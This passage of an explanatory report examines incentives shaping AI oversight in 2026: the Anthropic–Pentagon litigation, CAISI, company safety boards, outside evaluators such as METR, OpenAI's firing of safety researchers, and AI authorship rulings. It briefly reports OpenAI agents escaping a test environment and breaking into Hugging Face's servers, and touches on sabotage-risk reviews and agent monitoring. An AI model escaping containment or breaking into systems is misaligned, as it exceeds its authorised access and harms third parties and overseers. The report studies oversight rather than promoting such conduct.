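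The panel's disagreement became public at a hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Judge Karen Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" and saw no evidence of malice by the company. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao doubted that the court could second-guess Hegseth, and Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box." Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* warned that questions at a hearing may not predict votes, but in this case they did.

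On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, this time on a full record. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon, with Henderson dissenting. Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November.

### Different statutes and different tests

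The two courts reached opposite results partly because they applied different law.

| | Lin's court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose sabotage counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it | The same kinds of sabotage, but also extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
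| Test for punishing speech | Anthropic shows that its speech was a substantial motive, then the government must show it would have acted anyway | Anthropic must prove that its speech caused the exclusion |
| Result | For Anthropic on most claims | For the Pentagon, 2–1 |

Both statutes also require the Pentagon to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

Lin reasoned that, under the older statute, an American company that openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary planning covert sabotage. The newer statute does not use the word "adversary". In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas, joined by Rao, found ample support for the designation. He noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users.

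The statute's wording does not fully explain the ruling, since Henderson applied the same statute as Katsas and concluded that it did not authorize the exclusion. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, even though Congress's own words suggest it had other threats in mind.

The two courts also weighed the same kind of incident differently. Katsas cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's limits barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation, which he said left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform as needed. Lin found that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation, that the company had done nothing to stop it, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection. A judge who defers heavily to the military could treat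 such an exchange as a warning, while a judge who asks for evidence of sabotage would find none in it.

The courts also disagreed on whether the procedure was fair. Katsas held that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic of its exclusion and then given it a fair chance to respond. The newer statute allows delayed notice when the need is urgent. Lin held that the Constitution required notice before the exclusion. She saw no urgency, because Hegseth was prepared to keep using Anthropic as a supplier for six more months.

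### How the courts judged the Pentagon's motive

To decide whether the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its speech, both courts had to work out why officials acted, and they drew opposite conclusions from the same timeline. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes Judge Katsas's argument. He argued that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and that the Pentagon kept negotiating even after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January 2026, acting only when Anthropic rejected the contract term. Judge Lin stressed that the usage limits had caused no trouble for two years, and that officials first raised a supply-chain risk after the dispute became public.

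The timing doesn't show whether the Pentagon was responding to the refusal or to the criticism, because Amodei's statement of February 26 both rejected the contract term and criticised the Pentagon's demand. It would help to know how the Pentagon treats companies that refuse quietly, or that criticise it loudly and then sign.

The lawsuit forced the Pentagon to produce its records, which gave Lin better evidence than timing. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, made the official case for the designation in a four-page memo dated one business day after Hegseth announced it. Michael wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days later, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

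The Pentagon's explanation also changed. On March 17, Michael warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. A week later, he wrote only about the danger of future updates. By then, Anthropic had submitted evidence that it had no access to models once the military was running them. Lin concluded that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext.

Michael had been negotiating with Anthropic, which gave him a possible reputational incentive. An official whose talks are failing may want to show that the other side was impossible to deal with, or may want a threat to use in the next round. Pentagon rules assign this kind of risk assessment to a different official, the under secretary for intelligence. Michael said that reorganisations in 2025 had moved AI risk assessments to his office because it had the expertise. That could well be why he wrote the memo,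 but he still had a conflict of interest because he was assessing a company he was trying to get a concession from.

Hegseth's incentive is harder to identify. He threatened the designation three days before Trump's post. In January he had also ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include the "any lawful use" term, which suggests he already held this policy. A critic could still say he was showing loyalty, because he announced the designation soon after the post and the president can dismiss him at any time.

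Katsas gave little weight to the insults in Hegseth's announcement and thought its substance was about the contract. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) similarly argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, also filed a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit.

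Other agencies followed Trump's order within hours or days. The General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, immediately announced that it would suspend Anthropic's models. The State Department messaged staff to cancel everything with the company "ASAP", "[p]er POTUS". The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use Claude. The SEC also told staff to take Claude off an internal website.

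Congress gave those last two bodies some independence from the White House, and they complied four months before *Trump v. Slaughter* made commissioners easier to fire. Their leaders may have feared for their jobs. But federal agencies normally follow the president's instructions on what software to buy, so their compliance is weak evidence of how they would rule on an AI company's conduct.

### What the judges might have gained

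Lawsuits do not make judges' emails and drafts public, so there is much less evidence about the judges' motives than about Michael's.

Katsas and Rao have an obvious possible career incentive. Both appeared on Bloomberg Law's list of potential Supreme Court nominees, and they ruled for the president who would choose among them. Trump had also made his view of the case clear by calling Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs". But the ruling has other possible explanations. Courts commonly defer to the executive on national security, the newer statute is broader, and Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, may believe in strong presidential power.

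The vacancy studies suggest giving ambition only limited weight here. Even if ambition caused the whole increase found in the more cautious reanalysis, about two-thirds of contenders' pro-government votes during vacancies would have gone the same way without it. The proportion is probably higher in a national security case, where judges with no prospect of promotion also tend to defer to the government.

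Henderson is the closest comparison. She is also a Republican appointee, named by President George H.W. Bush, but she is in her eighties and has no realistic chance of promotion. Her dissent fits a theory of ambition, but it would also fit if older conservatives read executive power more narrowly, or if she just read the statute differently. In April, when the question was who would suffer more from delay, she had joined the same two colleagues in refusing to suspend the designation. Someone looking for a selfish motive could say that she wanted to be remembered for a bold dissent.

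Lin is open to a similar charge. President Biden appointed her in 2023, and trial judges are far more likely to be promoted under a president of the same party as the one who appointed them. A ruling against the Trump administration could therefore help her chances of promotion under a future Democratic president. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* highlighted the kind of line that gets a judge noticed: "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish critics.

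However, the judge ruled against Anthropic on its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she found that five of the agencies that had started to cut the company off had taken no final action. Those parts of the ruling got no headlines, but they may have made the rest less likely to be overturned on appeal. A judge would have that reason to include them whether she cared about the law or her record.

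In the D.C. Circuit case, a judge seeking esteem had different incentives from one seeking promotion. Fifteen of the 16 outside briefs listed in the opinion supported Anthropic. The people behind them included 149 former judges, a group of retired senior officers and service secretaries, and employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google. A judge who wanted the approval of the profession at large could have won it by ruling for Anthropic. But conservative judges now have an elite network of their own, as Devins and Baum argue, and its members may have admired the ruling Katsas wrote.

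A rehearing would produce more votes on the same facts. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. But a split along party lines could reflect either ideology or ambition. The vote of a Trump appointee whom nobody considers a candidate for promotion would best help distinguish the two.

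### Judges who step aside

American law disqualifies judges who have certain personal incentives. A federal judge must withdraw from a case if she, her spouse or a minor child living at home owns even one share in a party, or if a reasonable person might doubt her impartiality. The rule does not cover a judge who hopes for promotion from a president with an interest in the outcome.

Daily Journal's *Judge recuses in authors' copyright suit against AI companies* (2026) reports that Judge Trina Thompson withdrew in February from a suit in which authors were seeking up to $150,000 per work from Anthropic, Meta and other AI companies. She gave no reason beyond "finding myself disqualified", and the court's spokesperson had nothing to add.

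Her choice of words fits a legal bar to hearing the case better than a wish to avoid a long and difficult one, though judges do value their time. She or a relative might, for example, own shares in a defendant or know one of the lawyers. Judges don't have to explain, and their silence can protect a family's privacy, but it also prevents anyone from checking the reason.

This kind of withdrawal may become common in AI cases because authors and other plaintiffs often sue several large companies at once. If each judge's household had a one in ten chance of owning shares in any given technology company, independent of its other holdings, 47 percent of judges would have to withdraw from a suit against six such companies. The real figure is lower because holdings through ordinary mutual funds don't count.

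A Delaware dispute over Elon Musk's pay as chief executive of Tesla shows how a wealthy litigant can put pressure on a judge. Kathaleen McCormick, who heads the state's business court, struck down his $56 billion pay package. Musk then attacked her for years and urged companies to leave the state. Legislators, worried that companies would leave, weakened the rules that constrain powerful founders, and Delaware's top court later restored the pay package. The case did not concern AI danger, but Musk also owns an AI company, and McCormick's court hears suits against the directors of many others.

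In 2026, Musk accused McCormick of bias, alleging that she had endorsed a LinkedIn post taunting him. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, KKR Lawsuits Traded by Judges Over Conflict Concerns* (2026), she said that any endorsement was an accidental click, but she gave up his remaining cases and used Scrabble tiles in reassigning them. They went to Vice Chancellor Bonnie David, who quickly dismissed them. Shareholders would now have to sue in Texas, where such cases are harder to win.

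Judicial ethics rules could explain McCormick's withdrawal, because they protect the appearance of fairness as well as fairness itself. She need not have given in to pressure, as Musk's critics could say, or had a grudge, as his supporters could. Soon afterwards, David gave up a case of her own over ties to her former law firm, although the defendants objected and she wasn't facing attacks like Musk's on McCormick. The dismissal doesn't show that changing judges changed the result, because McCormick might have dismissed the suits too.

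The incentive for the next judge is clearer. Delaware's business judges serve 12-year terms and need the governor and state senate to reappoint them. They have seen a colleague face years of public abuse for ruling against one rich man, while nobody campaigns against a judge who rules in his favour. This resembles Leaver's model, in which firms publicise only the decisions that hurt them. David wrote that lawyers must not seek a new judge to gain an advantage, and that she hoped the request before her was "an outlier."

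### The government's AI testers

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that the department replaced him while he was still being hired, but ABC News reports that he was fired.

The timing suggests that officials may have doubted Burns's loyalty or feared looking soft on Anthropic, his most recent employer, which was suing the administration. Mitchell notes the connection but doesn't give it as the reason. The department thanked Burns, said it had decided to move in a different direction, and praised the "scientific leadership" of his replacement, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. An agency might also sensibly avoid a director who would have to test his recent employer's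 models, but if that was the concern, officials could have raised it before offering him the job.

Fall left in July after about three months. Neither *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (Mitchell, 2026) nor *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives a reason. Arvind Raman, who runs the standards institute that CAISI belongs to, also became CAISI's acting director. Even if both departures had innocent causes, staff who have lost two bosses in four months and don't know who will choose the next one have reason to be careful about whom they annoy.

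By August, members of Congress were asking why the center had suddenly stopped publishing its tests of AI systems. Someone might allege that officials wanted to hide results that embarrassed the industry or the White House. The center might also have judged its results too useful to attackers to publish, or lacked a permanent leader willing to approve them. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, so it may have had too few people to both test models and write reports.

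ABC News reports that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. Even a company that wanted weak oversight might do this, either because it prefers one federal tester it knows well to 50 states with their own rules or because it thinks government testing will reassure customers.

The most direct pressure is the request that staff report informally to a White House office. A formal reporting line at least shows Congress whom to question. With an informal one, a tester may hear what the White House would like without any order or written record. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan experts would carry out policy. Defenders reasonably argue that a neglected office of testers may do more good if someone near the president reads its work.

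The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center. It pointed to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks he had commissioned from his science advisers. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force. Putting him in charge makes sense if the main worries are cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also puts the work under an official whom the president can dismiss at will and whose agencies keep most of their findings secret.

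Britain's AI Security Institute is also part of a government department, so its staff are not formally independent of ministers. But it has a larger budget, and an agency that can pay for its own experts and computers has less need to please the companies whose models it tests.

### The export controls of June 2026

In June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's new models because it worried about their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The department lifted the controls, which had taken the models offline, after about two weeks. Mitchell quotes Anthropic as saying that CAISI's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong."

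Critics could explain this in two opposite ways. They could say that an administration already fighting Anthropic in court used a safety concern to hurt it, or that officials found a real danger and backed down when an important company and its customers complained. The dates fit both accounts, but they also fit a third that involves no personal incentive, in which officials saw a risk, Anthropic improved its safeguards, and the testers found that the improvement worked.

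Details of the tests would help to choose between these accounts. The third account would look much stronger if the old safeguards had failed a test that the new ones passed. Anthropic's statement is slight evidence against it, because the researchers reportedly thought the earlier safeguards were strong too, which makes the purpose of the controls less clear. But the statement is the company's own summary of the researchers' views, and the company has good reason to quote the most flattering part.

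The testers also had conflicting incentives, because they worked for the department that had imposed the controls. A favourable result could embarrass their superiors, but an unfavourable one would prolong a costly dispute. Once the department wanted to end the dispute, the favourable result became more convenient. This does not mean that the testers slanted their findings.

The episode also shows that refusal isn't always the safe choice for an official. Withdrawing a model that people already use does immediate, visible harm, unlike holding back an unreleased one. In the earlier example, Marsh's loss from a needless delay would be much higher than 0.2 after Kestrel's release, so she would accept a greater chance of danger before withdrawing it. Some of that reluctance to withdraw it is justified because cutting off users harms them, but the rest comes from the complaints she would face.

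### Elected attorneys general

State attorneys general can act against AI companies without waiting for Congress or a federal agency. Voters elect them in most states, and many later run for governor or the Senate, so their possible career incentive is unusually easy to see.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has sued OpenAI. He took office by appointment in 2025 and had to face the voters in 2026, so a critic could say he sued for publicity. Suing a famous company attracts attention immediately, while a defeat may come years later, after the attorney general has left office. An equally simple explanation is that he was doing his job, which includes protecting consumers and suing when he believes a product has harmed people in the state.

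The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated with OpenAI instead of suing. OpenAI is headquartered in California and incorporated in Delaware, and both states supervise charities, so the company needed their acceptance to restructure its for-profit business under its nonprofit parent. In October 2025, they let the plan go ahead after OpenAI agreed to conditions on safety and on the nonprofit's control. A critic might say that they feared driving away a valuable company or wanted credit for restraining it. Settling also gave them a certain result, while a lawsuit could have failed.

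The difference in tone between the Florida suit and the settlement does not show that ambition motivated one and public spirit the other. The three officials faced different legal questions, and all three answer to voters. Pennsylvania's trial judges gave longer sentences as their elections approached, so elections plausibly affect enforcement too. But attorneys general choose which cases to bring, whereas those judges mostly sentenced whoever came before them. A rise in lawsuits before an election could therefore mean either that attorneys general changed their standards or that they filed sooner.

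A useful study would follow the same attorneys general over time and compare those who can run again with those who can't because of term limits. The comparison would be imperfect, because a departing attorney general may be running for governor. The study would also have to count the complaints each office received but did not pursue. An official who sues one well-known AI company and ignores a dozen similar complaints about obscure ones looks more interested in publicity than one who pursues them all.

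Responding to voters is sometimes justified, though Maskin and Tirole's reasoning supports it less on technical questions. An elected official has some claim to decide whether a company should let children use a chatbot for companionship, because that is partly a question of values. But whether a model's safeguards would stop a skilled attacker is a technical question, and an attorney general who rules on it shortly before an election has a reason to please voters, who are the wrong audience for that question.

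## Company safety boards and outside evaluators

US law doesn't normally require official approval before a company releases an AI model, so the company makes most decisions about whether the model is safe enough. Its directors and staff take part, and it sometimes involves outside evaluators such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Directors, staff and evaluators all depend on the company in some way, but for different things.

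| Who judges | Who appoints them | Who pays them | Who can remove them | Shares in the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Directors of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI or the foundation, if anyone | The foundation's directors | None for independent directors, according to OpenAI before its 2025 restructuring |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Anthropic at first, then the existing trustees | Presumably Anthropic | Fellow trustees, who can decline to re-elect them after a one-year term | None |
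| Internal reviewers | Company managers | The company | Company managers | Usually some |
| METR's staff | METR | METR, mostly from donations | METR, though a company can end their access | None, under Anthropic's criteria for evaluators |

### Boards and internal reviewers

OpenAI's safety committee can delay a release until the company deals with a safety problem. Even if the committee's members own no shares, the foundation they serve has owned about a quarter of the business since the 2025 restructuring. Blocking a profitable model would therefore leave the foundation with less money to give away.

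Directors who confront management can also lose their seats. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid. Employees and investors pressed for his return, and he was back within days. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. A law firm's review later concluded that the dispute wasn't about product safety, but a director thinking of blocking a release would still have good reason to fear being forced out.

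Anthropic's trust elects some of the company's directors, and Anthropic designed it to eventually elect a majority. The trust doesn't approve models. Its trustees have no financial stake in releasing a model, but a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

Employees do most of the detailed safety review. OpenAI's leaders choose the staff who serve on its Safety Advisory Group. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team wrote an internal review of a 2025 company report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Anthropic showed that review to METR, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). An internal reviewer who expects an outsider to read her work has some reason to be careful, but the company still decides her pay and promotion.

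Owning shares can make a reviewer either stricter or more lenient than is best for society. Suppose a delay would cut the company's value by 1 percent and a disaster would cut it by half. A reviewer who cared only about her shares would release a model if the chance of disaster were below about 2 percent, which is stricter than the 4.8 percent that was best for society in Marsh's case. If outsiders bore most of the harm and the company lost only 10 percent of its value, she would accept a risk of up to about 9 percent. Owning more shares wouldn't change these thresholds, but it would strengthen her financial motive relative to her other motives.

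### What outside evaluators depend on

METR gets most of its money from donors. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. But it accepts a lot of free access to companies' models, which it uses for its own research as well as for evaluations. If it fell out with a company, it could therefore lose model access for its research as well as an evaluation assignment.

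Apollo Research, another evaluator, generally asks its clients to pay a market rate. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* rules out fees that depend on the outcome, as well as other grants or investments from companies it evaluates. These rules remove the crudest incentive but not the hope of repeat work, which was part of the problem with Gujarat's pollution auditors. That hope may be stronger for Accenture, which evaluates Anthropic and also earns money by helping businesses adopt Claude.

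Refusing fees doesn't give an evaluator control over the work. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that the company controls the terms whether it invites an evaluator or pays one. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write that the contracts are rarely public and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. *Frontier AI Auditing* has some authors who work for METR and Apollo, so they know these contracts well but also stand to gain if auditing grows.

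In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to what its own employees have. Anthropic's announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR clearly meets the equity and financial conditions, but its operational independence is less certain because Anthropic supplied six METR employees with equipment and workspace and can still require redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

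Evaluators also care what their peers think, and those peers want different things. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, partly by quoting METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. METR also worked from a research center that hosted some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

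*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as effectively as possible and has long taken AI catastrophe seriously. People in that movement may admire an evaluator who finds a frightening result, while the evaluator's friends at the company may prefer one who raises it tactfully. Some people belong to both groups. Peer pressure could therefore bias an evaluator's findings in either direction.

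### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators learn a lot from company staff, who have their own jobs to protect. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices, during which the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. Investigators with so little direct access rely more on what employees are willing to explain.

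News broke on October 1 that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization.

OpenAI and the three researchers have given different reasons for the firings. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out. The company gave no further details. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had blamed the way he communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR" was his job. In their letter, the researchers say that Balesni, who worked with other companies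 to keep AI systems monitorable, removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak could have had permission to talk to METR but told it something he shouldn't have, and OpenAI could have enforced a real rule more harshly because the information was embarrassing. Each side has a reason to prefer its own version, because the researchers need future employers to trust them and OpenAI needs staff and regulators to believe that it tolerates dissent. It would help to know what the researchers shared, and whether OpenAI has fired people for sharing similar material with other outsiders, such as commercial partners.

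The researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other advisory bodies. They said the company's communications about the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. That effect doesn't depend on who is right about the reasons for the firings. An employee who isn't sure which conversations with METR are allowed may have fewer of them, and METR could then reach a more favourable conclusion without being lenient.

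### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic shows that an evaluator can learn a lot when a company cooperates, but that the public may see little of what it learns. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

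METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Its main statistical estimate, from an index that combines many benchmarks, was 1.9 times, but other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

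A range that wide leaves room for an evaluator's incentives to influence the headline number, and outsiders can't easily check whether they did. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company's stated aim was to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered to its findings.

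Anthropic's reason is plausible, since details of how a leading developer trains its models would be valuable to rivals. The same reason could also be used to hide something embarrassing. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the report harder to check. Redactions mattered much less in an earlier METR exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Beyond what METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* noted, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

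Bot Mutiny also describes two disclosures that bear on METR's independence. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' capabilities. METR hadn't reached a conclusion, so the decision doesn't show that the answer was bad, but it does show that Anthropic controlled the scope of the work. In addition, one member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work, whereas a US official would have had to stay off the case entirely while negotiating for the job.

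### Criticism from an evaluator that needs access

METR still criticized Anthropic. In its public risk report in August, the company acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, in the private version the company put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

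This mattered because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic may have wanted to stay below it, but it also had an honest reason for caution, since it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low.

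METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. So far, criticism has not obviously cost it any.

| METR's criticism in 2026 | Its access afterwards |
|---|---|
| May: Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion | Eleven weeks inside Anthropic from August, then an ongoing arrangement |
| October: OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents had weaknesses | A new agreement with OpenAI in November |
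| November: Anthropic's models may have crossed the threshold by July | Too early to tell |

In its May review, METR (2026) found significant problems with Anthropic's reasoning and thought that a staff survey the company relied on provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Anthropic could have found another evaluator if it had wanted only praise. OpenAI's agreement came about six weeks after news of the dismissals and also covered three other assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

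These cases are evidence against the simplest theory of capture, in which an evaluator that depends on access never says anything unwelcome. They are weaker evidence that depending on access has no effect. METR is well known, and both companies had publicly promised to let evaluators in, so dropping it would have looked terrible. A company might find it easier to drop a little-known evaluator, and the public might never hear about it. Outsiders also can't see which criticisms METR considered and left out.

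Anthropic also had reasons to welcome METR's November finding. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been warning since September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and METR's conclusion supported his argument. Rapid progress appeals to investors, too. Finding that Anthropic had neglected a safeguard would have been a harder test of METR's independence.

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, now on METR's technical staff, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This counts against any suspicion that METR has the opposite bias, towards alarm, because a researcher who publishes a figure well above what colleagues expected is probably not just confirming what they already believed. However, a surprising result also gets more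 attention.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has a much longer public record than any AI safety board, although it rules mostly on social media posts. In 2020 the company, then called Facebook, chose four co-chairs, who helped it choose the other early members. The board now searches for new members itself, and the trustees of a separate trust formally appoint them. Members can serve up to three terms of three years each.

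Meta funds its Oversight Board through a trust, which pays the members. Trustees can remove a member for breaking the board's code of conduct but not for how she decides a case, so Meta can't cut her pay to punish a single ruling it dislikes. But Meta decides whether to put more money into the trust, so members who want the board to survive still have some reason to avoid displeasing the company.

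The board often overrules Meta. Its annual report for 2021 lists 20 decisions, 14 of them against the company. But the board chose those cases from more than a million appeals, and it had good reason to choose ones where Meta seemed to be wrong. Meta admitted a mistake in 51 of the 130 shortlisted cases. The 70 percent rate is therefore weak evidence of how the board would treat a typical case. Members may also want to overrule Meta fairly often, because a board that always agreed with the company would look pointless.

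Meta also loses little money when the Oversight Board overrules it on a post, since it usually only has to restore the post or take it down. The board's broader policy recommendations could cost more, but they aren't binding. A safety board that blocked a leading AI model might cost its company billions of dollars, and the Oversight Board's record can't show whether members with similar protection would do that.

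### The missing record

No comparable list of decisions exists for AI safety boards. Zico Kolter, who chaired OpenAI's safety committee, told the Associated Press in 2025 that it could ask for a release to be delayed, but wouldn't say whether it had ever halted or changed one. Without seeing the cases, outsiders can't tell whether a committee that has never objected is timid or whether the company is fixing problems before the committee sees them.

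Evaluators publish more, but their reports are hard to compare. METR's investigation of a break-in and its estimate of research speed cover different questions, so nobody can say which was more lenient. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that companies don't make standardized safety claims that could be cleanly confirmed or refuted, and that the field has no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. By contrast, researchers studying the FDA can at least check whether a drug was later withdrawn.

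The available samples are also far too small. In the experiment with professional auditors, working for the company raised the approval rate by 8 percentage points. A study of AI evaluators would need about 450 independent judgements from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap that size. It would also need the assessments that companies commissioned but never published, because withholding unfavourable reports makes evaluators look more lenient than they are.

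## Rulings on whether an AI is an author, a speaker or a person

The law treats AI systems as objects rather than legal persons wherever it has ruled on the matter, according to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025). Most safety reviews are private, but judges publish their reasons in these cases, so anyone can see which questions they answered and which they avoided. Three American cases raise the issue most directly.

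### Authorship

In 2019, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register the copyright in a picture. He named his program, the Creativity Machine, as the sole author and himself as the owner. The Copyright Office refused because no human had created the work. A trial judge upheld the refusal in 2023, and all three judges on a D.C. Circuit panel did the same in March 2025.

The Copyright Act never defines "author", which gave the judges some discretion. But in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, Millett (2025) pointed to many provisions that make sense only for humans. For example, a copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and an author's widow or children can inherit some of the rights. The Copyright Office had also formally required a human author since 1973, three years before Congress passed the current Act.

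A judge who wanted to rule for Thaler would still have had some arguments for doing so. Millett conceded that no single one of these features is essential. In the nineteenth century, the law recognised married women as authors even though they couldn't own copyrights. Companies can also count as authors of work they commission. Millett replied that the Act only lets a company be "considered" the author, after a human has created the work.

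The panel ruled on narrow grounds. Because the Act settled the case, Millett did not decide whether the Constitution also requires a human author. Thaler argued as a fallback that he was the author himself because he had built and used the machine, but he had given up that argument earlier in the case. Millett left the policy question to Congress and added that there would be time to deal with machines like Data, the android in *Star Trek*, when they arrive. Wolters Kluwer's commentary *Thaler v. Perlmutter* calls the case easy, or at least one that the court presented as easy, and predicts little practical effect because a person who uses AI can still be the author.

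The government defended the refusal under President Biden, and again under President Trump in *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026), so judges had no career incentive to side with Thaler. But the text of the Act also supported the refusal, and one of the three judges, Judith Rogers, was a senior judge in her eighties with no realistic prospect of promotion.

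In the *Los Angeles Times* column *judges find that AI does not have human intelligence*, Hiltzik inferred from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear the case in March 2026 that the justices agreed with Millett. The refusal doesn't show that they agreed, because the Court turns down most petitions without giving reasons and can still take up the question later.

### Speech

The judge had more discretion in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the wrongful-death case against Character AI. Megan Garcia sued after her teenage son killed himself. The defendants, who included Google, argued that the First Amendment protects users' right to receive what a chatbot produces. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway accepted that the company could invoke its users' rights, but wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage".

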